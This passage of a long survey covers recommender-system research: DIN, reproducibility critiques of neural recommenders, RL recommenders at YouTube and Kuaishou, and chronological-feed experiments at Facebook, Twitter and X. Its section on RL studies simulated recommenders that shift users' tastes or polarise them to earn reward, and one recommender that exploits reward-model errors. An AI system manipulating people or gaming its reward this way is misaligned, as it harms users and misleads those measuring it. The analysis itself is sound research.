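Here eⱼ is the embedding of the j-th product in the shopper's history, v_A is the embedding of the advertisement, and a is a small network that outputs how relevant they are to each other. Unlike the weights in SASRec, these need not add up to 1. If a shopper has viewed nine pieces of clothing and one phone case, and relevant products get a weight of 0.8 and irrelevant ones 0.1, the weights total 7.3 for a T-shirt advertisement and 1.7 for a phone advertisement. Forcing both totals to 1 would hide how much stronger the interest in clothing is.

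DIN uses a shopper's history but ignores its order. Zhou and colleagues tried adding a recurrent network and saw no improvement, which they attributed to shoppers jumping between several interests at once. *Deep Interest Evolution Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2018) then introduced a recurrent design that tracks how interests change and whose updates depend on the advertisement. It did better in a live test on Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace. *Deep Context Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2023) also accounts for the other items that surrounded each past click.

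| Model | Live test | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved GRU4Rec | Video portal, 2.5 months | Existing tuned system | Watch time about 5%, clicks about 4%, both per request |
| Deep Interest Network | Alibaba advertising, almost a month in 2017 | Earlier neural model | Click rate up to 10.0%, revenue per thousand showings 3.8% |
| Deep Interest Evolution Network | Taobao advertising, five weeks in 2018 | A neural model without attention | Click rate 20.7%, revenue per thousand showings 17.1% |
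| Deep Context Interest Network | Online advertising, two weeks | Deep Interest Network | Click rate 1.5%, revenue per thousand showings 1.5% |

The advertising gains are large, but they concern clicks in slots that would have held some advertisement anyway, so they don't show that people shopped for longer. Alibaba also chooses how to balance clicks against revenue. It ranks advertisements by the predicted click rate raised to a power above 1, multiplied by the advertiser's bid, and a higher power favors clicks over revenue. If DIN's two figures come from the same setting, revenue per click fell by almost 6%.

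### Re-running the published models

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, checked how much neural methods had improved recommendation on public data. They collected all 18 long papers from four leading conference series between 2015 and 2018 that proposed a deep-learning method for producing a ranked list of recommendations. They asked the authors for missing code and data, waited 30 days, and managed to reproduce the results of seven papers.

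They then compared those seven with simple methods, most of them variants of the neighborhood methods of the 1990s and 2000s. They tried 35 settings of each simple method and used the published settings for the seven neural methods. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. The seventh, Mult-VAE, was 10% to 20% more accurate than the best of these simple methods, but it did not consistently beat SLIM, a linear model from 2011.

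Some neural models did no better than a list of the most popular items, the same for everyone. On a data set from the review site Epinions, such a list included the right item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a neural model called CMN. Another model, SpectralCF, looked far better than any simple method on the test data its developers had shared, but popular items were heavily overrepresented in those data. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the same ratings into training and test sets at random, SpectralCF did worse than the neighborhood methods and no better than the popularity list.

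The critics faulted the comparisons more than the networks. Researchers had often tuned their own model but left the older ones at default or borrowed settings. Some had used the test results to decide when to stop training. Others had compared a new network only with earlier networks, which had never beaten a well-tuned simple method. A longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

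Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, examined one influential model more closely. Neural collaborative filtering replaces the dot product of matrix factorization with a neural network that takes both embeddings and learns how to combine them. A large enough network can imitate any continuous function, including a dot product, so many researchers assumed that it would do at least as well. Rendle and colleagues, who worked at Google, tuned ordinary matrix factorization and ran it on the original test data:

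| Method | MovieLens: right item in top 10 | Pinterest: right item in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 45.4% | 27.4% |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 70.9% | 87.8% |
| Matrix factorization, as run by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 71.1% | 87.6% |
| Matrix factorization, as run by Rendle and colleagues | 72.9% | 89.0% |

On MovieLens, both versions of matrix factorization beat the neural model. On Pinterest, the neural model is 0.2 points ahead of one version and 1.2 points behind the other, so either method could come out ahead there, depending on which version of matrix factorization was used. Rendle and colleagues also trained networks on artificial data to imitate a dot product, and found that doing so accurately took a large network and a lot of data. They acknowledge that better tuning might improve the neural model too. They object to replacing the dot product with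 a network, but not to using a network to compute the embeddings, as YouTube did.

### Public data and live systems

Defenders of the neural models can reply that public data sets lack what makes these models useful. MovieLens 1M, a standard test set, has a million ratings by about 6,000 people. Alibaba's logs for DIN had more than 2 billion examples from 60 million people and recorded the products, shops and categories each person had viewed. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues also complain that researchers in 2019 commonly used data sets of a few hundred thousand ratings, ten years after the Netflix Prize ended. Public data sets are also fixed files. Zhou and colleagues trained on two weeks of logs and tested on the following day, which is closer to what a live system does.

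Zhou and colleagues' results support part of this reply. They measured how often a model ranks an item the person chose above one the person didn't, counting only the improvement over guessing. Logistic regression scored 24% below the basic neural model on Alibaba's logs, but only 1.6% below it on a MovieLens set of 20 million ratings. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap was also 24% on Amazon electronics reviews, a public set with fewer than 2 million examples. Zhou and colleagues themselves also call logistic regression a weak baseline.

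More detailed input mattered at least as much as the new architecture. When Zhou and colleagues gave the basic model the identity of every product a shopper had viewed, along with a new method of preventing overfitting, its score rose by 9.7%. Without any protection against overfitting, accuracy fell rapidly after the first pass through the data. DIN's attention mechanism added 6.1% in a separate comparison. The version they tested live combined attention with the new method and a new activation function, and together these raised the offline score by 11.7%. The 10% gain in clicks therefore came from the whole combination, and attention may account for only about half of it.

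The critics' results hold for the task they tested, predicting people's choices mostly from a small table of past choices. They undermine the claim that neural networks are inherently better at that task. They don't overturn the live gains, which came from different models and much richer data. The evidence on sequence models is less clear. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues left them out of their count but cited *Evaluation of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms* (Ludewig and Jannach, 2018), in which very simple methods beat a recent neural one in most cases. In Kang and McAuley's tests, the original GRU4Rec did worse than a popularity list on three of four data sets, but they gave it people's whole histories, whereas its designers had built it for single visits.

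Researchers are still replicating recommender studies. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 replication of BPR, a common way to train matrix factorization, and a 2025 replication on whether product-bundle recommenders treat products fairly. Neither retests the industrial gains. Outsiders can run DIN's published code on public data, but they can't repeat the live test without Alibaba's shoppers and logs and the older model that DIN replaced.

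## Reinforcement learning and the pursuit of long-term engagement, 2018 to 2026

YouTube's 2016 networks, GRU4Rec and the Deep Interest Network all predict a person's next response, such as the next click or the minutes spent on the next video. A recommender built only on such predictions doesn't account for what the person does afterwards. Suppose someone would watch a celebrity clip for four minutes, then watch something else for two minutes and leave. If shown the first episode of a cooking series instead, they would watch it for three minutes and then watch five more minutes of video. Ranking by minutes spent on the next video puts the clip first, although the episode leads to eight minutes of viewing in total and the clip to only six.

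Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system on the effects of its choices over time, so it can favor recommendations that lead to more engagement later. From 2018, engineers at YouTube and then at the Chinese video app Kuaishou reported live tests of RL recommenders. In most of these tests, engagement rose by less than 1%. The method also worried safety researchers, because a system rewarded for future engagement might increase it by changing what people like.

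### A feed as a decision process

RL describes a feed in four terms. The state, s, is what the system knows about the person at a given moment, such as their viewing history and the time of day. The action, a, is what the system shows them. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward, r, is a number computed from the person's response, such as minutes watched. The response also changes the state, and the system chooses its next action from the new state.

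Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of present and future rewards:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, the system counts only the immediate reward, as before. If γ is 0.9 and the later viewing comes in the next step, the cooking series is worth 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 and the clip is worth 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8.

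### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, applied RL to one of the models that fetched candidate videos for YouTube. A separate model still ranked the candidates. A recurrent network turned the person's history into the state, and a softmax over millions of videos gave the policy. An established algorithm called REINFORCE then adjusted the policy's parameters θ in this direction:

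∇J(θ) = Σ Rₜ·∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The term ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes video aₜ more likely in state sₜ. Training weights this change for each logged recommendation by the reward that followed, so a video followed by 40 minutes of viewing gets four times the weight of one followed by 10.

This formula is correct only if the policy in training also chose the logged recommendations. YouTube's logs came from older versions of the policy and from other models, which recommended items at different rates. Chen and colleagues illustrated the problem with ten items that give rewards of 1 to 10. An old system shows the worst item most often (10 times in 55) and the best item least often (once in 55). Plain REINFORCE then learns to show each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the logs. The best and worst items both end up with a probability of 4.5%, and the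 average reward is 5.5, compared with 10 if the system always showed the best item.

The remedy is to multiply each push by an importance weight:

ω = π(a|s)/β(a|s)

Here β(a|s) is the probability that the older systems would have shown the video. If the new policy would show it 2% of the time and the old ones 0.5%, the example counts four times. With this correction, the simulated policy settled on the best item. YouTube had no record of β, so Chen and colleagues trained a second softmax to estimate it.

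In principle, the correction should also include the same ratio for every later step, but the product can become very large. Ten ratios of 2, for example, multiply to 1,024. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current step and capped it at e³, or about 20, which added a small bias but improved stability. When they raised the cap to e⁵, or about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends their method to several steps.

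YouTube also shows many videos at once, whereas the formula above looks for the single best one. If the system draws K videos from the policy, the chance that a particular video appears at least once is:

α(a|s) = 1 − (1 − π(a|s))ᴷ

Training should raise α instead of π, which multiplies each push by:

λ = K·(1 − π(a|s))ᴷ⁻¹

With K at 16, a good video with a 1% probability gets a push 13.8 times as strong. At 30%, when the video is almost certain to appear on the page, the multiplier drops to 0.08, which leaves room for other videos. In a simulation with two good items and eight poor ones, the uncorrected version put nearly all its probability on the best item. The top-K version split it roughly 60 to 40 between the two good ones, according to the reading of the published chart in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

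Chen and colleagues tested the parts one after another on YouTube:

| Addition | Compared with | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data from 5% of users who saw partly random choices | The same model without such data | +0.07% | – |
| Importance weight | REINFORCE without it | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | Importance weight alone | +0.85% | −0.16% |

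These gains can't be added together, because each improved system became the control for the next test. The top-K result looks reliable, since removing the correction in a later test reduced viewing time by 0.66%. It is also good evidence that a stronger optimizer can raise engagement, because both groups in each test used the same definition of reward.

It is much weaker evidence about long-term planning. None of the tests compared REINFORCE with a model that predicted only the next response. The reward covered just 4 to 10 hours, and the experiments ran for days. The top-K correction fixed a mismatch between training on single videos and showing a whole page, which would be worth fixing even in a recommender that ignored long-term effects.

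### SlateQ and the gain from looking ahead

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested looking ahead more directly. Their method, SlateQ, estimates the long-term value of a whole page, or slate. Even 20 items make 1,140 different slates of three, far too many to learn about one by one at YouTube's scale. SlateQ instead learns a value for each item and combines them:

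Q(s, A) = Σ P(i|s, A)·Q(s, i)

Q(s, i) is the present and future engagement expected if the person chooses item i, and P(i|s, A) is the chance that they choose it from slate A. The formula assumes that people choose at most one item and that the items they pass over don't affect them later. The network learns Q(s, i) by adding the engagement with item i to the discounted value of the slate the person sees on their next visit.

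In a three-week test on YouTube's home page, Ie and colleagues took the existing ranking model and replaced its prediction of immediate engagement with this long-term value. The test group's sessions had more engagement time, and the difference was consistent and statistically significant. The researchers charted the daily gain but gave no overall percentage. Since the network design and inputs stayed the same, the gain came from the change of objective.

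### Training on return visits

Return visits are harder to train on than minutes watched because they happen less often and have many causes besides the last few videos. One of the YouTube engineers described this difficulty with coauthors in a 2022 abstract on Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page.

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, attempted it at Kuaishou. Their policy doesn't pick videos. At each request, it picks the weights of the value function, one for each of eight predicted responses such as watch time, likes and comments. The app then shows the six top-scoring videos. Training tries to minimize the gaps between one session and the next:

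T₁ + γ·T₂ + γ²·T₃ + …

T₁ is the time from the end of the first session to the start of the second, T₂ is the next such gap, and so on. The value of γ is 0.95. Outside events can delay anyone's return, so training divides each gap by its predicted length. Training also rewards watch time and interactions, so retention is only part of the policy's objective.

The control group used weights from a standard trial-and-error search. The gains built up slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until about day 100, when app opens were 0.45% higher and daily users 0.2% higher. For an app with 400 million daily users, 0.2% is 800,000 people. A two-week test would have missed most of the gain. Cai and colleagues don't explain the sharp rise. They also don't specify what the older search was maximizing, so some of the gain may come from a different objective rather than a better way of pursuing the same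 one.

More recent systems at Kuaishou use other long-term signals. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that values a recommendation by the relationship it builds between a viewer and a video maker. *SWIM* (2026) changes the last stage of the feed, where one model generates about 70 possible lists from 60 candidates and another, trained on whole sessions, picks the best.

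| Source | Live test at Kuaishou | Use of the app | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | More than 100 days | App opens +0.45% | Next-day +0.053%, seven-day +0.063% |
| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* | 20% of users, November to December 2024 | Time in app +0.083% | Weekly +0.021% |
| *SWIM* | 5% of traffic, seven days | Time in app +0.351% | Seven-day +0.048% |

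People spend more than two hours a day on Kuaishou, so the largest of these time gains is about 25 seconds per person per day. That gain also comes from the shortest test, where novelty effects are most likely.

Pinterest trains its recommender on activity later in the same visit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports statistically significant gains from tests lasting three to four weeks. One of its main measures is "successful sessions", which the company chose partly because they correlate with weekly active users. Keen users could just do more of everything, so the correlation doesn't establish that increasing the number of successful sessions will bring people back.

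### Small gains in mature systems

By 2026, an RL model was ranking the videos on YouTube's watch page, and language models were helping to redesign that model. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that wrote changes to the ranking model's code, trained the changed versions and chose which ones to test on users. The agents made changes to the network, its training method and the reward. One agent multiplied the existing reward by a new signal of whether the person was actively engaging with the site.

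Wang and colleagues report nine changes on two parts of YouTube. Six of them significantly raised an unnamed YouTube-wide metric, by 0.03% to 0.08%. On the watch page, better training and architecture added 0.06% each, and two changes to the reward added 0.05% each. The largest gain on a single part of the site was 1.10%, but only 0.08% across YouTube. On average, the agents' changes did better on the YouTube-wide metric than 64% of the team's ordinary launches in the preceding six months. A typical launch therefore seems to raise the metric by a few hundredths of a percent.

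Optimizing harder can also fail to raise engagement. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender trained with RL against a reward model, a second network that predicts how people will respond. The first version changed the time people spent by a statistically insignificant 0.01%, and its developers concluded that higher scores from a reward model need not produce more engagement. A second version, which limited training to examples where the reward model seemed reliable, raised time spent by 0.23% in a separate test. The first version had probably raised its scores by exploiting errors in the reward model rather than by recommending items people liked more.

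Some recent gains are much larger but harder to attribute to RL. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports 9.6% to 29.2% more likes, follows, comments and forwards at Kuaishou. In that test, a generative recommender trained on user feedback replaced a whole pipeline of older models. Views of newly posted videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in its lighter version.

### Changing people to earn reward

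A recommender can raise future engagement by finding something a person already likes, as with the cooking series, or by changing the person. If a week of angry political videos makes someone check the app more often, RL credits the videos with the extra visits. With enough data, the system can detect this pattern without any intention to manipulate or any concept of anger.

Krueger and colleagues argued in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that short-sighted training may not prevent a system from learning to cause auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the system's data caused by its own output. A news feed causes such a shift, for instance, when it drives away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. An incentive to cause these shifts is "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive didn't exist. Krueger and colleagues simulated a recommender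 that learned to predict clicks, and added an outer loop that trained several copies and kept the more successful ones. The outer loop could reveal the incentive because it favored copies whose recommendations had made users easier to predict.

Choosing launches by A/B test works as a similar outer loop. Through these tests, companies could select a system that changes people, even if every model in it predicts only the next click. But an A/B test gives the company only a few numbers about each variant, so it is a much less precise way to find such a strategy than RL on millions of individual histories.

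In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) used a causal diagram to trace two routes from an RL system's recommendation to its later reward. In the intended route, the person responds to what they see. In the other, the recommendation changes the person's opinions, which then change their later responses. User tampering is "learnable" if the system can gain reward through the second route. It is "exploited" if the trained policy recommends something it would not have recommended if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

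They then simulated a feed that gave each user 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five types of user. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the others. Each article from the opposing side made such users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

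The trained policy identified which side a user was on during roughly the first quarter of the sequence. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and later gained clicks from their stronger attachment to the left. It used the same strategy on every type of user except centrists.

By a rough calculation, showing a strong-left user 30 left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the 75% limit, showing those first would bring about 0.8 clicks from the eight and 16.5 from the next 22 left-wing articles, or 17.3 in total. With only ten recommendations, the same tactic would bring 2.3 clicks instead of 4, so it would not benefit a policy with that horizon.

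Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, placed simulated users' tastes on a circle. The users gradually adopted tastes suited to what they expected the feed to offer, and in some parts of the circle they chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted policy, an RL policy, and an RL policy penalized for shifting tastes. They scored the chosen items by the users' current tastes, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

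| Policy | Current tastes (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

RL produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted policy by moving nearly all users' tastes to the same part of the circle. Judged by their original tastes, users were getting almost nothing of value. The short-sighted policy also shifted tastes, though less. The penalty prevented most of the harm but also eliminated all the extra engagement.

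### What the simulations assume

These results show that standard training methods can find a strategy of changing people when one exists and increases reward. They can't show that such a strategy exists for real people, because the researchers built it into the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which RL would manipulate users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarization rule on studies of social media, but greatly simplified it. They also chose an algorithm guaranteed to approach the best policy for the simulated world, a guarantee no one has for YouTube.

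SlateQ's own simulation had the opposite result. Ie and colleagues assumed that good items lengthen a session and poor ones shorten it. RL then recommended better items than the short-sighted policy did, and its gain over random recommendations was about twice that policy's gain. In both kinds of simulation, RL learned to recommend whatever the designers' assumptions rewarded, so the relevance of the results depends on which assumption describes real users better. Both may be true of different people or different kinds of content.

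The deployed systems also had less opportunity to tamper than the simulated ones. Chen and colleagues' reward covered only 4 to 10 hours, so it couldn't credit a change in someone's politics that raised engagement months later. Cai and colleagues' system has a longer horizon, but a discount of 0.95 per session effectively limits it to about 20 sessions, or four days for someone who opens the app five times a day. It can also adjust only eight weights, so it can't plan a sequence of particular videos. It could still learn that favoring some kinds of response brings people back sooner, whether by pleasing them or by forming a habit.

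Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering also covers more than manipulation. If a music app introduces someone to jazz because jazz fans listen for longer, that counts as tampering, yet the listener may be grateful. This would be an exploit only if the listener would reject the change on reflection.

### Field evidence and what logs could reveal

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. The published live tests from YouTube and Kuaishou don't measure it either. They measure engagement and retention, which would rise whether a system found better videos or changed viewers' preferences. The tests provide no evidence that a deployed recommender has learned to tamper with its users, but they weren't designed to detect tampering.

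News reports can't settle the question either. WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019) describes a New York Times story by Kevin Roose about Caleb Cain, who was drawn into far-right videos partly by YouTube's recommendations. Roose used a Google researcher's talk to explain YouTube's AI. This single case can't show what Cain would have watched under an older model, or whether training had rewarded the system for changing his views.

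Small average gains don't rule out serious effects on a few people. A 0.05% rise in viewing could mean that everyone watches a second or two more, or that one person in a thousand watches 50% more. Platforms could check which happened by comparing the heaviest users in the test and control groups, as well as the averages.

A platform could test whether recommendations had changed people's tastes by randomly assigning users to an RL policy or one that optimizes only short-term engagement for several months, then showing both groups the same random selection of items. The groups should respond alike if the RL policy had only matched existing tastes better, but differently if it had moved people toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. The partly random recommendations that YouTube already uses for training would be of limited help, because they come from videos the model rates highly for each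 user.

Showing that the system had learned to cause the change would take more detailed logs. For each request, engineers would need the state, the candidates, the probability of each candidate, and its predicted immediate and later engagement. They could then look for items that the policy kept showing despite poor immediate engagement, like the right-wing articles in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. The policy would be showing some of those items only to learn a person's interests. Retraining it on simulated users with fixed tastes would help separate these from items shown to change someone's tastes, because the retrained policy would still explore but could not increase engagement by changing anyone. That requires a good model of real users, and Carroll and colleagues found that a model learned from logs can understate the problem. Their model ranked the policies correctly, but scored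 plain RL at 1.28 by users' original tastes when the true figure was −0.08. The platform would also have to ask people whether they welcomed the change, because a new hobby and a compulsion can produce the same clicks.

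## What happened when platforms switched ranking off, 2014 to 2026

The live tests at YouTube and Kuaishou mostly compared one ranked feed with a slightly different one, so they measured the latest improvement rather than the total effect of ranking. To measure the total effect, platforms and academics have given some people a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first and makes no predictions about the person. People used the platforms less without ranking, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The published reductions run from 3% in 2018 to 38% in 2022, but the experiments differ too much to show that the effect grew as the models improved.

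A chronological feed is the closest available thing to a recommender with no optimizer strength, but its strength isn't quite zero, because people have already chosen whom to follow and recency is itself a useful signal, as Zhong and colleagues found with related videos. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the chronological groups at large platforms also usually keep some quality filters and rules about variety. The ranked feed contains many terms besides predicted engagement, so switching ranking off removes some quality controls along with the engagement predictions. Either loss could make people leave sooner.

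### Facebook's internal tests

Facebook has sorted its News Feed by predicted appeal since 2009. Much of the evidence about its early tests comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. One is a 2014 report titled "Feed ranking is good". According to ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021), a summary of Washington Post coverage, people without ranking spent less time in their feeds, posted and interacted less, and logged in less often. The summary gives no effect sizes. It also describes the test as "permitting" users to turn ranking off. If only some of them did so, the results would partly reflect existing differences between those people and everyone else.

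In February 2018 a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off ranking for 0.05% of users, or roughly a million people. Kantrowitz (2021) described the results in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, which Big Technology's *Facebook News Feed Only Showing a Few Posts 2018* (2022) reposts. People scrolled for longer to find something interesting, saw more advertisements as they scrolled, and hid 50% more posts. They saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. Facebook normally shows far fewer of these posts because people complain about them. The first layer of filtering for harmful content stayed on, but the researcher's measures of such content still rose sharply.

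Total time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended, according to an internal document from the same year that Cunningham and colleagues cite, apparently about the same test. People can scroll for longer and still spend less time overall if they visit less often, and the researcher did find that the number of sessions was declining. For example, if someone who opens the app ten times a day for three minutes starts staying 3.3 minutes per visit but averages only 8.8 visits a day, their daily time falls from 30 minutes to 29, or by about 3%.

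The test also reduced "meaningful social interactions", Facebook's term for exchanges such as comments between friends, by 20%. Facebook had announced in January 2018 that its feed would favor these interactions. Ranking thus affected them much more than it affected total time, so a study that measures only time can understate a recommender's effect on what it is designed to increase.

Advertising revenue rose during the test because people scrolled past more advertisements. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* argued that a company interested only in revenue should therefore have abandoned ranking, but conceded that annoyed users might eventually leave and the extra revenue would be lost. The decline in sessions suggests that users had already begun to leave.

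Three months later, a Facebook employee reviewed the case for ranking in an internal presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" The employee's answer was "Probably", although they wrote that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous" at the company. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, quote the employee as calling the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". Usage and engagement dropped immediately wherever Facebook disabled ranking. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*, the employee also warned that ranking by engagement could favor problematic posts, because they are often more engaging. This was one person's assessment, and colleagues disagreed with parts of it in the comments.

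According to the presentation, ranking leads people to accept more friends with whom they have little in common, because it hides most of what those friends post. When Facebook then switches ranking off, people see all of it. The chronological feed in such a test is probably worse than the one they would have had if Facebook had never introduced ranking, because they would have kept a shorter list of friends. This argument affects how to interpret every later test.

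The gap between ranked and chronological feeds can more than double without any improvement in the model if the pool of posts grows. Suppose a person reads 50 posts a day, the appeal of posts follows a bell curve, and the model's scores correlate with true appeal at 0.5. If friends produce 100 posts a day, ranking selects the highest-scoring half, which are on average 0.40 standard deviations more appealing than a chronological selection. If a longer friend list raises the pool to 1,000 posts a day, the same model selects the highest-scoring twentieth, and its advantage rises to 1.03 standard deviations. Improving the model's correlation to 0.6 while keeping the pool at 100 would raise the advantage only to 0.48.

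### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The first large test designed with outside academics ran for three months around the US election of November 2020. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to the normal ranked feed or one that showed the newest posts first. The academics worked with researchers at Meta, which could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds and could not censor the findings.

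Cunningham and colleagues report that average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The research team instead compared Facebook participants with the average US monthly user, reporting in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) that those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day and those with the chronological feed 37% more. If the average user's time is set at 100, the two groups spent 173 and 137. That is a reduction of 21%, not half, and is close to the 20% Cunningham and colleagues give.

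These numbers also show that the participants were unusually heavy users. A chronological feed might reduce heavy users' engagement more than other people's, because they scroll far enough to reach its dull parts, or less, because their habit of opening the app is stronger. So the 20% figure may not apply to a typical person.

Some participants moved to rival apps, most of which had their own ranking, so the drop in Facebook use overstates any drop in total time on social media. A person whose Facebook feed becomes dull while TikTok stays the same has a better alternative than if every app had changed at once. Ranking can greatly affect one company's share of people's time even if it has little effect on their total time.

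The chronological feed also changed the quality of what people saw. Posts from untrustworthy sources increased by about 69% on Facebook, where they were normally 2.6% of the feed, and by about 22% on Instagram, where they were normally 1.3%. Posts with uncivil content fell by 43% on Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the rise in untrustworthy content to the removal of quality terms that the ranked feed included. Some of the 20% may therefore come from those terms rather than from predicting engagement.

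### Twitter's long-running holdout

Twitter began ranking its feed by predicted engagement in 2016 and kept some users on a chronological feed from that year as a holdout group. These users saw about 38% fewer posts per day, according to a 2022 paper by Bandy and Lazovich cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

Participants in the 2024 workshop reported that at several platforms with long-running chronological groups, time spent and retention in those groups remained substantially lower for months or years. Cunningham draws the same conclusion in *Ranking by Engagement*, an essay on how platforms use such ranking. These long holdouts answer the objection that short tests don't give people time to adapt, since someone might unfollow tiresome accounts and, after some months, enjoy a chronological feed as much as the ranked one.

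The 38% figure measures posts shown rather than minutes spent. These can differ because someone who finds a feed dull may scroll past more posts in the same time, as people did in Facebook's 2018 test. The figure also depends on how the researchers treated people who stopped using Twitter. If they counted those people as seeing zero posts, the 38% reflects both their departure and the drop in posts seen by people who stayed. If they averaged only over active users, the full loss was larger.

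Like other holdouts, these tests don't measure any benefit that comes from authors posting more when ranking helps them reach an audience. A platform that stopped ranking for everyone could therefore lose more than any of these experiments measured.

### Switching ranking on and off at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching ranking both on and off. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between the ranked "For you" tab and the chronological "Following" tab, so the researchers could pay them to stay on one tab without the company's cooperation.

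The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two settings for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned setting always or most of the time. In a smaller group whose setting the researchers could observe through a browser extension, 89% had done so.

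Engagement was an index built from survey answers about people's use of X. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the index was 0.14 standard deviations higher for those who switched to the ranked feed than for those who stayed, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. In a simpler comparison, 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Among people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one lowered the index by 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

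The political results were similar. Switching ranking on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, and switching it off did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues explain this partly by whom people follow. The ranked feed introduced people to new accounts, and some people followed them. Those follows remained after ranking was switched off, so the accounts' posts also appeared in the chronological feed. To check this, the researchers collected chronological feeds from people who had switched to ranking and from people who had never left the chronological setting. The first group's feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts.

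The same mechanism could explain why engagement fell so little. If ranking had already helped people find accounts they liked, the chronological feed would keep some of ranking's benefit. The study doesn't establish this, though. It found that people had newly followed conservative activists, but it detected no change in the share of entertainment accounts they followed, even though entertainment made up 52% of posts in the ranked feed and 42% in the chronological one.

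Self-selection is another possible explanation. People on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older, used X more often and relied on it more for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics and the asymmetry in the political results remained, but they could not rule out differences in traits like a desire for control.

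The asymmetry in engagement is uncertain. The 95% interval for switching ranking on runs from a rise of 0.03 to a rise of 0.25, and the interval for switching it off runs from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01. The estimated rise after switching on is about 0.085 larger than the estimated fall after switching off, but the margins of error imply an interval for that difference of roughly −0.04 to 0.21, so the two effects could be equal in size. They may look different partly because only the rise was statistically significant.

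The extension also recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in each tab. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one. Part of this difference arises because a chronological feed shows recent posts, which have had little time to collect likes. But the ranked feed also drew from a much larger pool, which included posts from accounts the person didn't follow. Even a simple list of popular posts from across X would have had far more likes than a feed of followed accounts. The gain of 0.14 therefore combines the effects of the model and the larger pool.

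### A simulated switch for a whole network

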